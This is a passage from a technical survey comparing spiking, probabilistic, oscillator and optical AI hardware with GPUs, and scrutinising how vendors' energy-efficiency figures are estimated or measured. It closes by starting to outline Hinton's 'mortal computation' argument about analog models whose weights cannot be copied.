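Richter and colleagues trained the same kind of model to produce more zeros. Each layer sets values close to zero to exactly zero and keeps the large ones, which matter most for quality. This removed up to 76% of the multiply-accumulate operations with little loss of quality. They project that the model would run up to 37 times as fast as on a small GPU and use 16 times less energy, but they calculated these gains from the earlier Loihi 2 measurements and didn't run the new model on the chip.

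The factor of 37 probably applies to reading a short prompt. The earlier system read 6,632 tokens per second, and multiplying that by the projected gain of 3.5 for prompts gives about 23,200. That is 37 times the Jetson's speed of 627 tokens per second on a 500-token prompt. For writing text, the same arithmetic gives a factor of about 15 to 18.

### Spiking language models on GPUs

Most other spiking language models have run only on GPUs. Pan and colleagues made SpikingBrain, in versions with 7 and 76 billion weights, by converting Qwen2.5-7B and training it further on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. They report that it starts answering a prompt of 4 million tokens more than 100 times faster. The speedup comes from forms of attention that need less computation, which would work just as well without spikes.

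*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which has 5 billion weights and is derived from Qwen3-4B. The model averages 66.3% on eight tests, compared with 69.6% for Qwen3-4B. The gap is wider on harder tasks. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, its reasoning version scored 33% and Qwen's scored 77%, though further training raised the 33% to 47%. The abstract mentions running the model on neuromorphic chips, but the power figures come from a simulated 28-nanometre circuit that the group never manufactured. In simulation, the circuit used 46.5% less power than an ordinary 8-bit design.

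Liu tested SymbolicLight V1, a spiking model with 194 million weights, on an ordinary GPU. About 90% of the spike signals sampled at the model's input stage were zero, but the GPU still did all the calculations, including those involving zeros. The model generated 22.8 tokens per second, compared with 91.5 for a GPT-2 model of similar size, and used about three times the energy per token, based on rough power readings. Its perplexity was 7.7% higher.

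| Model | Weights | Where it ran | Quality | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatMul-free model, Abreu and colleagues | 370 million | 24 Loihi 2 chips | 39.6%, conventional model 41.1% | 405 mJ per token, measured without input and output layers |
| Sparse version, Richter and colleagues | 370 million | Projected for Loihi 2 | Close to the original | 5.4 times less than the original when writing, projected |
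| SpikingBrain | 7 and 76 billion | MetaX GPUs | Reported as similar to open models | No measurement on a neuromorphic chip |
| SpikingBrain2.0 | 5 billion | Nvidia GPUs | 66.3%, Qwen3-4B 69.6% | 46.5% less power in a circuit simulation |
| SymbolicLight V1, Liu | 194 million | Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti GPU | Perplexity 8.90, GPT-2 8.27 | About 2,850 mJ per token, GPT-2 about 905 |

Reports of larger energy savings usually rely on estimates. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) reports that a spiking model with 125 million weights uses 9.43 millijoules per sample, compared with 126 millijoules for an ordinary model, and keeps over 93% of the ordinary model's accuracy. The paper calculates the energy by multiplying the number of operations by the energy each would take on a simulated 45-nanometre chip. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) likewise estimates an ordinary network's energy use from its multiply-accumulates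 and a spiking network's from its additions. Such calculations leave out the energy used to move weights. *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes the energy for each bit moved from memory, but its figures are also estimates.

### Is spiking the right approach?

There is a good case that today's language models don't benefit from spikes. Text has no natural timing that spiking neurons could use, so turning each number into a series of spikes adds steps that the task doesn't need. Language models also depend on fairly precise values. In the final configuration of Abreu and colleagues' Loihi 2 model, 8-bit messages between neurons would have lowered the average score by 10.7%, while 16-bit messages didn't lower it at all. They chose 16 bits, so the best result on a spiking chip comes from a model that doesn't use one-bit spikes.

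Developers have also had to remove much of what makes a neuron spiking. Pan and colleagues write that the standard spiking neuron's step-by-step dynamics are poorly suited to large-scale training, and both versions of SpikingBrain simplify them. The remaining features are mostly low precision, many zeros, memory close to the arithmetic and more efficient attention. A digital chip can use all of these without spikes, as NorthPole does with local memory.

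Advocates reply that current models use spikes badly because they start from networks designed for GPUs. Katti and colleagues cite a proposal to encode information in the timing of spikes, which is claimed to need 10,000 times fewer computational resources than a conventional network. No one has yet shown this saving with a large model on a chip.

The reply from sensing and robotics is more convincing because time is already part of the input there. An event-based camera sends a signal only when the brightness at a pixel changes. If 1% of its 300,000 pixels change, the chip receives 3,000 events instead of a full picture, and it can start reacting as soon as the first one arrives. The neuron's leak is useful too, since it gradually removes information that is too old to matter for steering.

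Researchers have flown a drone using a Loihi chip running spiking networks that handle every step from the camera signal to the control commands. Another group built a navigation system on SpiNNaker that recognises routes through vegetation, modelled on how ants find their way. Katti and colleagues expect such low-power devices to be the main near-term use of neuromorphic chips. They think racks of these chips are unlikely to work alongside GPUs in data centres soon, partly because the chips lack the software and cannot process many requests together.

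## Chips that compute with oscillation, thermal noise or light

The small Hopfield and Ising networks that Mathews and Hasler built on an FPAA computed their answers by settling into a low-energy state. Several companies and university groups now want to run generative AI in much the same way.

### Letting the physics find the answer

Proteins fold by a similar process. Quanta Magazine uses the example of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. The cell makes lactase as a chain, and heat shakes the chain through many shapes until it settles into the most stable one. The order of the chain's building blocks determines which shape is most stable.

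In a machine of this kind, the engineer sets the couplings between simple units. Each coupling makes two units tend to agree or to differ. The machine starts in a random state, changes by its own physics, and a circuit reads the units once they have settled. If each unit $s_i$ is either +1 or −1, the energy is

$$E = -\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j - \sum_i h_i s_i$$

A positive coupling $J_{ij}$ lowers the energy when units $i$ and $j$ agree, and the bias $h_i$ pulls a single unit towards one value. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026) show in *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* that optimisation and associative memory both fit this form. The units can be ordinary circuits, tiny magnets, superconducting devices or light. The MUSASINO-1 computer of 1957 already stored its bits in the timing of oscillations.

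A machine that only lowers its energy can get stuck in a state that no small change improves, even if a much better state exists. Random noise can push it out of that state. Image generators also need randomness so that the same request can produce different pictures.

### Probabilistic bits

A probabilistic bit, or p-bit, is a circuit that switches randomly between +1 and −1, with odds that its neighbours control. Kaiser and Datta (2021), in *Probabilistic computing with p-bits*, place it between the ordinary bit, which has a definite value, and the quantum bit. Each p-bit adds up its neighbours' values $m_j$, multiplied by the couplings, and its own bias:

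$$I_i = \sum_j J_{ij}\,m_j + h_i$$

It then draws a new value. The update rule in *Mean-Field Assisted Deep Boltzmann Learning with Probabilistic Computers* (2024) makes the probability of +1

$$P(m_i = +1) = \frac{1 + \tanh(\beta I_i)}{2}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the input counts against the noise. With no input, the odds are even. A large positive input makes the bit almost always +1.

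In a pair of p-bits with a coupling of 1, no biases and $\beta = 1$, each p-bit's input is the other's value. The second p-bit becomes +1 with a probability of 88% if the first is +1, and 12% if the first is −1. The energy is −1 when they agree and +1 when they differ. After many updates, the pair visits each state with a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta E}$, which is 44% for each of the two states where they agree and 6% for each of the two where they differ.

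If the first bit is given a bias of 0.5, both bits are +1 in 64% of samples and both −1 in 24%. The second bit has no bias of its own, but it is now +1 about 68% of the time. Biases on a few bits can influence the rest of a large network in the same way.

Two connected bits shouldn't update at the same moment. If they differ and a strong coupling favors matching values, each copies the other's old value, so they still differ. Designers therefore divide the bits into groups with no couplings inside a group and update one group at a time.

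To train such a network, software compares its samples with the training data. If the two bits agree in 95% of the training data but only 88% of the samples, the coupling is too weak, and raising it to about 1.47 makes the two figures match. A digital computer can run the same procedure, but it has to generate every random number and calculate every sum. A p-bit gets its randomness from a physical source in the device, such as a transistor's thermal noise or, in *CMOS + stochastic nanomagnets* (2023), a magnet small enough for heat to flip.

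That helps most in models that do a lot of random sampling. A diffusion image generator alternates between running a neural network and taking a random step. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) proposes doing the random step on p-bits and leaving the network on a GPU. But a language model makes only one random choice per token, after millions or billions of multiplications.

### Extropic's Z1

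The American company Extropic gets around this by averaging the samples. If a p-bit is +1 in 88% of samples and −1 in 12%, its average is 0.76, which is $\tanh(1)$. In general, the average is the tanh of the weighted sum, and many neural networks already apply tanh to a weighted sum. A p-bit can therefore act as one unit in an ordinary network if the chip samples it often enough.

Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) introduces the Z1 chip. Z1 has 269,568 p-bits built in standard transistor technology, updates them more than 50 million times a second and uses less than 1 watt. Extropic had sent the design to the factory by summer 2026 and plans early access in 2027.

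Each p-bit is coupled to only 16 others. Extropic's *Z1T* (September 2026) describes language models designed around this limit. The models represent each input with four p-bits, weighted 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, so the values +1, +1, −1 and +1 stand for 11/32, or about 0.34. Because each input takes up four of the 16 couplings, each output can depend on only four inputs, compared with 512 in an ordinary layer of the same width.

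Ordinary attention doesn't fit on the chip, so the Z1T models replace it with running sums of keys and values, giving extra weight to recent tokens. An FPGA beside the Z1 chips calculates these sums. It also looks up each token's embedding, averages the samples, adds each block's input back to its output, and does the large final multiplication that scores every possible next token. The Z1 chips compute the sparse weighted sums with their tanh functions and pick the next token.

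Averaging takes time because each extra bit of precision needs four times as many samples. Extropic's timing estimate assumes 32 samples per output. If the true value is 0, an average of 32 samples is typically off by 0.18, a large error on a scale from −1 to 1. The company's main results on model quality don't include the rounding to four p-bits, so they don't show how good the model's text would be on the chip.

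### What "over 100x" refers to

Extropic advertises "over 100x energy efficiency gains vs GPUs". The company estimated this figure rather than measuring it on Z1, though it based the p-bit part of the estimate on experiments with an earlier chip. The AI model in the estimate has four layers and would be tiny even by 2019 standards. Extropic estimates that it uses 294.5 nanojoules per token, with the FPGA using 97% of that energy and the Z1 chips using the other 8.7 nanojoules.

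The H100 would use 139 times as much energy if it reached 10% of its peak speed, 28 times as much at 50%, and 14 times as much at 100%. The H100 estimate is for a dense version of the model, so the GPU would use most of its energy on connections that the sparse model doesn't have. A digital chip designed for sparse networks could also skip those connections.

The 294.5 nanojoules exclude the final multiplication and moving data between Z1 and the FPGA. Extropic says that doing the multiplication on the FPGA brings the total to about 136 microjoules, more than 450 times the advertised figure. The H100 figures also exclude this multiplication, so including it for both chips wouldn't reduce the ratio between them by a factor of 450. In an ordinary model, the final multiplication takes a smaller share of the computation as the layers get wider, because the computation in the other layers grows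 with the square of the width. With four inputs per output, the computation in those layers grows only in proportion to the width, as the final multiplication does, so its share doesn't shrink in the same way.

Idle power is another problem. Extropic assumes that the FPGA draws 1.5 watts of static power and that a single stream of text takes 58.8 microseconds per token, which comes to 88 microjoules per token. The estimate of 294.5 nanojoules can therefore hold only if many streams share the hardware. A single stream would also waste most of a GPU's capacity, and Extropic measured the H100 at 0.006% of its peak speed in that case.

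A large model would also need many Z1 chips. Each chip has about 2.1 million couplings and each weight takes four, so one chip holds at most about 530,000 weights. A model with 7 billion weights would need about 13,000 chips, more than it would with HERMES. Extropic plans a cluster with a billion p-bits for 2027, which could hold at most about 2 billion weights. The company's training experiments suggest that sparse models get less out of each calculation than dense ones, so its hardware has to make up the difference by doing each calculation more efficiently.

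Nobody outside Extropic appears to have tested the Z1T estimates. In Communications of the ACM's *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool*, the physicist David Wolpert says the field as a whole still needs "a lot of work" on algorithms and chip design. The article also lists scaling up to large language models as an unsolved challenge.

### Oscillators

Oscillators can encode information in their phase, the point each has reached in its cycle. In the Kuramoto model, the standard description of such networks, the phase of oscillator $i$ changes at the rate

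$$\frac{d\phi_i}{dt} = \sum_j J_{ij}\,\sin(\phi_j - \phi_i)$$

if all the oscillators naturally run at the same frequency. Suppose one is at 0° and another at 90°, with a coupling of 1. The first speeds up, the second slows down, and they meet at 45°. With a coupling of −1, they move apart until they are half a cycle apart. Thousands of oscillators with different couplings settle into complicated patterns, which can encode an image.

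Unconventional AI, a startup that raised $475 million in December 2025, released an image generator of this kind in June 2026. According to Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*, the model, Un-0, starts with a large group of oscillators at random phases. A smaller group, set to phases that stand for "shoe" or "train", shifts their phases through trained connections. After a fixed time, the system records all the phases, and a conventional neural network decodes them into pixels.

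Un-0 runs as a simulation on ordinary hardware. On small images (64 by 64 pixels), its FID score (a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones; lower is better) improved from 8.41 with 6,656 oscillators to 6.74 with 16,384. Unconventional AI, which released Un-0, compares it with the early versions of today's methods and says that conventional generators are still better. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* is therefore too generous in calling the results comparable to those of state-of-the-art diffusion models.

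In *The next substrate for intelligence*, Krishnamoorthy says the company aims for a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency in five years. It calls its approach "dynamical systems", meaning that simple elements interact by simple rules until they reach a result. Nellis reported for Reuters on 26 October 2026 that the company had developed its first test chip and had nearly completed a second. It appears not to have published speed or energy measurements from either chip.

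Sun, Liu and colleagues improved on Un-0's design in *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (2026). Un-0 needs new coupling strengths whenever the user asks for a different kind of image, which on an analog chip could mean reprogramming and recalibrating the couplings. Their version keeps the couplings fixed and changes one bias per oscillator. With 4,096 oscillators, its FID on CIFAR-10 was 5.37, compared with the 8.86 reported for Un-0.

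To test whether the oscillators contribute anything, a decoder was also trained on random numbers alone. It averaged 10.14, against 5.41 for the full system (lower is better), so the oscillators clearly help.

A related machine that uses continuous spins instead of oscillators would need a projected 110.6 nanojoules per image, based on circuit simulations. Adding the decoder raises the total to 5.9 microjoules, even if the decoder runs on an efficient in-memory chip. The physical core therefore uses about 2% of the energy, close to the 3% that Extropic estimates for the Z1 chips. Making either core more efficient would hardly change the total, so designers would have to move more of the model into the core to save much more energy.

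Physical oscillator chips exist, but they have mostly solved problems outside AI. The University of Minnesota's *Coupled-oscillator-based Ising chip COBI proves significantly superior in key benchmarking tests* describes an optimisation chip that used less energy than deeply cooled quantum computers. In work closer to AI, the American Institute of Physics describes an oscillator network that replaces the first layer of an image classifier. It reached 92% accuracy, compared with 93% for software, but the researchers measured only the device and modelled the network.

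### Multiplying with light

Like a crossbar, optical processors usually multiply inputs by weights and add the results. One design represents each input by the brightness of a different colour of light. Each beam passes through a filter that transmits a fraction equal to the input's weight, and a detector measures the total light. With inputs of 1 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and 0.25, the detector receives 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.

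Another design uses interference between light beams to multiply by a matrix. When two beams with amplitudes of 1 and 2 meet at an even beam splitter, one output carries their sum divided by $\sqrt{2}$, about 2.12, and the other carries their difference divided by $\sqrt{2}$, about −0.71. Adjustable splitters produce other combinations, and a mesh of about $N^2$ of them can multiply by any $N \times N$ matrix, up to an overall scale factor. The result is ready as soon as the light has crossed the chip.

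The light itself needs little energy. Detecting $n$ photons involves a random error of about $\sqrt{n}$, so distinguishing 256 levels takes roughly 65,000 photons. At the infrared wavelengths common in optical fibre, that is 8 femtojoules, plus whatever is lost on the way to the detector. Each extra bit of precision again quadruples the energy.

The surrounding electronics need more energy. The inputs usually come from digital memory, so a DAC and a modulator encode them in light, and a detector, an amplifier and an ADC turn the result back into digital values. In the unbuilt optical accelerator mentioned earlier, converters and amplifiers would use two-thirds of the energy. As in a crossbar, a larger matrix spreads this energy over more multiplications.

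But optical parts are large, because they can't be much smaller than the wavelength of the light. If each splitter took up 0.01 square millimetres (an illustrative value), a 4,096 by 4,096 layer would need about 168,000 square millimetres, over 1,000 times the area of HERMES. A smaller mesh would have to load the layer piece by piece from electronic memory, so the chip would again spend energy fetching weights.

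A machine that settles into an answer can also use light. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti cite one from 2016 with 100 optical spins, each connected to all the others.

### Running large models

An engineer can take an existing language model and, with some retraining, put its weights on a crossbar or an optical multiplier. Z1 and the oscillator machines need models designed for them, so their developers can't just use the best open models. A spiking chip saves energy by doing little when its input is quiet, but a p-bit keeps drawing new values and an oscillator keeps oscillating, so they have to save energy by using less for each update.

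Attention is again the hardest part. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti discuss how oscillators could compute it by synchronising, so that queries line up with matching keys. But if the keys had to be stored as couplings between oscillators, the chip would have to rewrite couplings for every token. Most crossbars don't run attention for the same reason.

| System | Task | Basis of the result | Energy figure |
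|---|---|---|---|
| Z1T, Extropic | Small language model | Modelled, partly from tests of an earlier chip | 294.5 nJ per token, without the final multiplication |
| Un-0, Unconventional AI | Small images | Simulated oscillators on digital hardware | None |
| Spin machine, Sun and colleagues | Small images | Circuit simulation | 5.9 µJ per image, with decoder |
| Oscillator layer, AIP | First layer of an image classifier | Measured device, modelled network | 24 attojoules per operation, for the layer alone |

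A convincing test would run a complete language model on physical chips and measure the power of the whole system, including the FPGA, lasers and converters. It should compare that power with what a compressed digital model of equal writing quality uses, since a GPU could also save energy by running a worse model. Ideally the developers would repeat the test with models of several sizes, up to at least a few billion weights, because a model that large would have to span many chips. An energy estimate from a single Loihi 2 chip proved far too low for the full 24-chip system.

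## What the efficiency claims measure

An efficiency claim is a ratio of two measurements. If a company says its chip is 100 times as efficient as a GPU, it normally means

$$R = \frac{\text{useful output per joule on the new chip}}{\text{useful output per joule on the GPU}}$$

with $R = 100$. A watt is a joule per second, so "tokens per second per watt" and "tokens per joule" are the same unit. A chip that writes 20 tokens per joule is ten times as efficient as one that writes 2, provided that both do the same work under the same conditions.

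### What has to match

In a fair energy comparison, both chips should run the same task with equal accuracy, since a smaller, less accurate model takes less energy on any hardware. They should also use the same numerical precision, because 4-bit arithmetic takes less energy than 16-bit. The manufacturing process also affects energy use, so if a 14-nanometre chip uses less energy than a 4-nanometre one, its design advantage is probably larger than the energy ratio suggests.

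Batch size often matters more than any of these. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured an H100 running Llama-3.1-8B. Each token took 4.03 joules with one request at a time, 0.29 joules with 16 and 0.091 joules with 64. A rival chip would therefore look 44 times more efficient against the single-request figure than against the 64-request one.

No standard correction exists for this. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared single requests with a normal load on a server with eight H100s. Single requests took 6.6 times as much energy per token on average, with a range of 2.9 to 18.5. Software also affects energy use. In *TokenPowerBench* (2025), two optimised serving programs used 25 to 40% less energy per token than a basic one.

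Finally, both energy measurements need the same boundary, whether that is a memory array, a chip, a card, a server or a whole data centre with its cooling. Widening the boundary raises the total by a larger percentage for an efficient chip. DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, report that each server holding IBM's NorthPole cards draws 615 watts when idle. Sixteen of the cards draw about 672 watts while running a small language model, so including the server nearly doubles the total. Eight H100s at 700 watts each draw 5,600 watts, so the same 615 watts would add only 11%.

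### Operations per joule and answers per joule

Chip makers usually quote efficiency in TOPS per watt, which is trillions of operations per joule. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the H100's peak as 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token, so the H100 would generate about 87 tokens per joule at its peak. In the batch measurements, it generated 0.25 tokens per joule with one request and 11 with a batch of 64.

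TOPS per watt can make an in-memory chip look worse than it is, as well as better, because chips differ in how close they come to their peak efficiency in use. Katti and colleagues list 5.65 TOPS per watt for the H100, more than twice the 2.48 of HERMES in its accurate mode. The H100 figure would be about half as high without Nvidia's assumption that the chip can skip half the weights because they are zero. When generating text for one user, an H100 also spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, while HERMES stores them where it computes.

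Counting tokens comes closer to measuring what users want, but some tokens are useless. When a batch mixes long and short prompts, simple software pads the short ones with blank tokens. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) found that this padding made the energy per real prompt token rise with batch size. Reasoning models can also keep generating tokens after their accuracy stops improving, which is why *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) proposes measuring utility per joule.

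A chip that uses 0.1 joules per token but needs 4,000 tokens for a correct answer uses 400 joules, twice as much as a chip that uses 0.2 joules per token and needs 1,000 tokens. The difference between energy per token and energy per correct answer matters for noisy hardware, which may need extra steps to reach the same accuracy, as the diffusion model on flash chips did.

### Why a 100-fold gain shrinks

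Suppose matrix products take a share $f$ of a system's energy and a new chip makes them $s$ times cheaper. The whole system improves by

$$R = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If matrix products use 80% of a system's energy and become 100 times more energy-efficient, the system's total energy use falls to 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 of its original level, a 4.8-fold improvement. Even if the products took no energy, the improvement would be only 5-fold. If matrix products used 95% of the energy, the same 100-fold improvement would make the whole system about 17 times more efficient.

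An analog chip also adds converters. If they use a tenth as much energy as the digital matrix products did, they add 0.08 to the total, and the 4.8-fold gain drops to 3.5.

Measurements of HERMES give a rough idea of how much energy the circuits around the memory cells use. At full speed in its fast mode, the chip uses all 4.2 million weights once every 133 nanoseconds and draws about 6.5 watts, which works out to 206 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per multiply-accumulate. A cell with a conductance of 10 microsiemens at 0.1 volts, as in the earlier worked example, would dissipate 13 femtojoules in that time, or about 6% of the total. The other 94% would go to converters, input drivers and control circuits. The cell values are illustrative, so 94% is only a rough upper limit on the converters' share.

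EnCharge also gives a much lower figure for the whole chip (24 TOPS per watt) than for matrix multiplication alone (150). If both figures apply to the same circuits, the multiplication uses about a sixth of the energy.

### NorthPole against the H100

IBM's NorthPole is a good test case because the published results include most of the numbers needed to check its headline gain. *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) describes running a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 cards, one for each of the model's 14 layers and two for the output layer. The system generated 28,356 tokens per second at 42 watts per card, or 42.19 tokens per joule. An H100 generated 406 tokens per second at 700 watts, or 0.58 tokens per joule, so NorthPole produced 72.7 times as many tokens per joule.

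However, NorthPole was handling 28 requests at once and the H100 only one. IBM gave the H100 a single request because a GPU responds fastest that way, and NorthPole still took less than half as long per token. The factor of 72.7 is therefore relevant to a user who needs the fastest response. A comparison for a user who wants to minimize energy use should have the GPU run a batch too.

| Chip | Requests at once | Time per token | Tokens per joule | NorthPole's advantage |
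|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 1.0 ms | 42.19 | – |
| H100 | 1 | 2.5 ms | 0.58 | 72.7 |
| H100 | 16 | 4.8 ms | 4.78 | 8.8 |
| A100 | 64 | 20 ms | 7.98 | 5.3 |
| L4, a low-power GPU | 1 | 9.3 ms | 1.50 | 28 |
| L4, a low-power GPU | 64 | 46 ms | 19.18 | 2.2 |

Even these ratios may be too high. Appuswamy and colleagues could not measure the GPUs' power at each batch size, so they used one figure throughout and acknowledge that this may underestimate the GPUs' efficiency. The H100 in the batch measurements drew 288 watts with 64 requests. If it drew that much instead of 700 watts in IBM's 16-request test, NorthPole's advantage would be 3.6 instead of 8.8. In the batch measurements, going from 16 to 64 requests cut the H100's energy per token by a further factor of 3.2, so a fully loaded H100 might come close to NorthPole, though each user would wait longer.

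NorthPole also ran at lower precision. It used 4 bits for both the weights and the values passed between layers, while the GPUs used 4 bits for the weights and 16 for the values, because the IBM group knew of no GPU software for the all-4-bit version. The NorthPole version was nearly as accurate as the original model, scoring 29.2% on a programming test compared with 30.0%. The H100, however, had the advantage in manufacturing, since it is a 4-nanometre chip and NorthPole is a 12-nanometre one.

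NorthPole does the model's ordinary multiplications on a fixed schedule, so it isn't event-driven. Kashif and colleagues nevertheless repeat the 72.7 figure as evidence about event-driven neuromorphic hardware, and suggest that NorthPole performs about 100 times fewer operations than the H100.

The advantage also seems to depend on the size of the model. DeBole and colleagues later ran a model with 8 billion weights on 84 cards in six servers. With 28 users, the system generated 10,341 tokens per second and drew 10.0 kilowatts, including the servers, which is about 1 joule per token. At 50 watts per card, the cards alone would use 0.41 joules per token. The H100 used 0.29 joules per token with 16 requests, running a model of similar size with 16-bit weights instead of 4-bit ones.

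The two tests used different models and text lengths, so the comparison doesn't prove that the H100 is more efficient. But NorthPole falls behind because its 84 cards form a chain and each request can occupy only one stage at a time, so 28 requests keep only about a third of the cards busy. More requests would help, but their stored conversations also have to fit in the on-chip memory. Doubling the maximum text length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens halved both the number of users, to 14, and the output. The system remained very fast, at 2.8 milliseconds per token for each user.

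### How much of the gain needs analog

NorthPole is entirely digital. Appuswamy and colleagues attribute its performance mainly to its fast on-chip memory and only secondarily to low precision. A chip can therefore get much of the benefit of in-memory computing without analog circuits, and the fairest baseline for an analog chip is a digital chip that also keeps its weights close to its arithmetic units.

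*CHIPSMORE* (Chong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides such a baseline, though only for a simulated chip. The 7-nanometre design holds the model's weights in analog arrays of resistive memory and computes attention in digital routers between the arrays. Running Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, it would generate 36.24 tokens per joule with one request, 27 times the H100's 1.34. With four requests, it would generate 64.73 tokens per joule, 19 times the H100's 3.40.

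The largest batch tested on CHIPSMORE was four requests. Its best figure is about 6 times the 11 tokens per joule that the H100 reached with 64 requests on a similar model with 16-bit weights. CHIPSMORE would probably improve with larger batches too, since four requests can't fill a 32-layer pipeline. The evaluation covers speed, power and area, but not whether the noisy analog cells would preserve the model's accuracy.

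The same comparison includes H2-LLM, a design that places digital arithmetic next to the memory. It is 7.5 times as efficient as the H100 with one request and 8.2 times with four. CHIPSMORE is 3.6 times as efficient as H2-LLM with one request and 2.3 times with four. If these figures are right, the larger part of the 27-fold gain doesn't need analog computing. Chong and colleagues also find that the network and its routers use most of CHIPSMORE's power, so making the analog multiplication more efficient would save little more.

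Other simulated designs support this. *Sangam* (2025) describes a design that adds digital logic to ordinary memory chips, and reports text generation 6 to 10 times as fast as on an H100, with energy savings of "orders of magnitude". *PICNIC* (2025) claims 57 times the H100's efficiency for an analog design with optical links, running a model with 8 billion weights. Switching off idle parts of the system cuts its power by as much as 80%, and a digital chip could do that too. The claim is also based on an H100 generating 0.98 tokens per joule. With the measured figure of 11 tokens per joule, the design would be about 5 times as efficient as the H100.

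### From theory to a running service

A theoretical estimate gives the efficiency that might be possible if everything else goes well. A simulation also includes the circuits that were modeled, and a chip measurement includes the circuits that were actually built. Only a measurement of a complete system includes idle parts, communication and software overhead. The table orders the main claims by how much of this they include.

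| Basis | Example | Gain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Crossbars that solve equations | Up to 5,000 times over digital computers | A figure for the Milan chip itself |
| Company estimate | Z1T, Extropic | 14 to 139 times an H100 | The final multiplication, data movement |
| Simulation | CHIPSMORE, Chong and colleagues | 19 to 27 times an H100 | Larger batches, accuracy |
| Measured chip | HERMES | 0.4 to 1.7 times an H100 in peak operations per joule | A language model |
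| Measured chips running a model | 370-million-weight model on Loihi 2 | About 2 to 3 times a small GPU board | Input and output layers |
| Measured cards running a model | NorthPole, 3 billion weights | 2.2 to 72.7 times various GPUs | The server |
| Measured servers running a model | NorthPole, 8 billion weights | None claimed | A GPU system measured the same way |

IBM has connected the NorthPole rack to its cloud service, but still describes it as a research prototype. There are no published energy figures from ordinary commercial use for any of the systems in the table.

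An accurate measurement can also be misleading. Kashif and colleagues cite a result in which Loihi 2 used about 0.0025 millijoules to classify an image, while GPUs with similar accuracy used 10 to 30 millijoules, or 4,000 to 12,000 times as much. The images came from MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits that even very small networks can classify.

Such a network uses little of a GPU's capacity. An idle H100 draws about 69 watts, so leaving it on for 0.2 milliseconds uses 14 millijoules. The GPU figure may mostly reflect the energy needed to keep a large chip on. If the GPU could classify 1,000 images in the time it takes for one, its energy per image would fall to between 4 and 12 times Loihi 2's. The larger ratio is still relevant to a device that processes one image at a time, but an engineer would build that device with a small digital processor, so that processor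 is the right baseline.

### How fast digital chips improve

New hardware has to compete with the digital chips on sale when it arrives. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, updated in 2026, estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, efficiency doubles about every two years and rises 5.4-fold in five years. The efficiency of complete AI supercomputers improved more slowly, by about 34% a year up to early 2025.

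Most of the comparisons above use the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Four years of 40% annual improvement give a factor of 3.8, so CHIPSMORE's 27-fold gain would be about 7-fold over a typical leading chip of 2026. If the design took another five years to reach customers and didn't improve in that time, the gain would fall to 1.3-fold. These estimates are rough because the trend is in peak operations per joule and the 27-fold gain is in tokens per joule.

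Useful output may be growing faster than peak operations. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agent work. These figures measure capacity rather than energy, but a GPU that does more work at similar power also becomes more efficient.

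### How much room physics leaves

Katti and colleagues expect the digital trend to slow, because conventional transistor circuits are approaching an estimated floor of about 100 femtojoules per operation. The H100's peak of 5.65 TOPS per watt equals 177 femtojoules per operation, or about 350 if skipped zeros are not counted as operations. By this estimate, digital arithmetic can become two to four times more efficient.

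The 100-femtojoule floor is a practical estimate for today's kind of circuit, and simpler operations on fewer bits can take less energy. The thermodynamic limit for erasing one bit at room temperature is about 3 zeptojoules, more than 30 million times lower. Digital chips could also save more energy by moving less data than by doing arithmetic more efficiently, since an H100 uses far more energy to fetch a weight than to multiply with it.

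Analog circuits are limited by thermal noise instead. In the earlier example, overcoming it took about 1 femtojoule at 8 bits and four times as much for each extra bit. The energy required passes the digital floor of 100 femtojoules between 11 and 12 bits, so analog can go below that floor only at low precision. HERMES, whose cells store 3 to 4 bits, uses 206 femtojoules per multiply-accumulate, far more than thermal noise requires. Its surrounding circuits probably account for most of the difference, and they have the same practical limits as other transistor circuits.

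Smaller transistors make those surrounding circuits more efficient, but they don't lower the thermal limit. If a newer process halves the voltage range, the levels are half as far apart, so the circuit needs four times the capacitance to keep the noise small enough. The energy, $CV^2$, then stays the same. An analog chip can still save energy by using larger arrays or leaving out conversions altogether.

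## Models that cannot be copied off their chip

A digital model is a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on another machine. The neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton argues that a model trained on analog hardware, by contrast, might work only on the device it learned on.

### Hinton's argument

Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" in 2022 for a computation whose learned values are useful only on one particular piece of hardware. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes him as saying that such a computation "dies with the hardware". At Google, Hinton had been trying to design analog language models that would use much less power. In an interview excerpt in *Geoffrey Hinton*, a page of personal notes, he says this work made him realise how large an advantage digital models have, and that this made him more worried about AI.

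The argument that such hardware would be safer has five steps:

1. Analog devices differ, even if they have the same design.
2. A model trained on one device comes to rely on that device's particular properties.
3. Its weights are therefore useless on any other device.
4. So separate devices can't pool what they learn by exchanging weights, and what a device has learned is lost when it fails.
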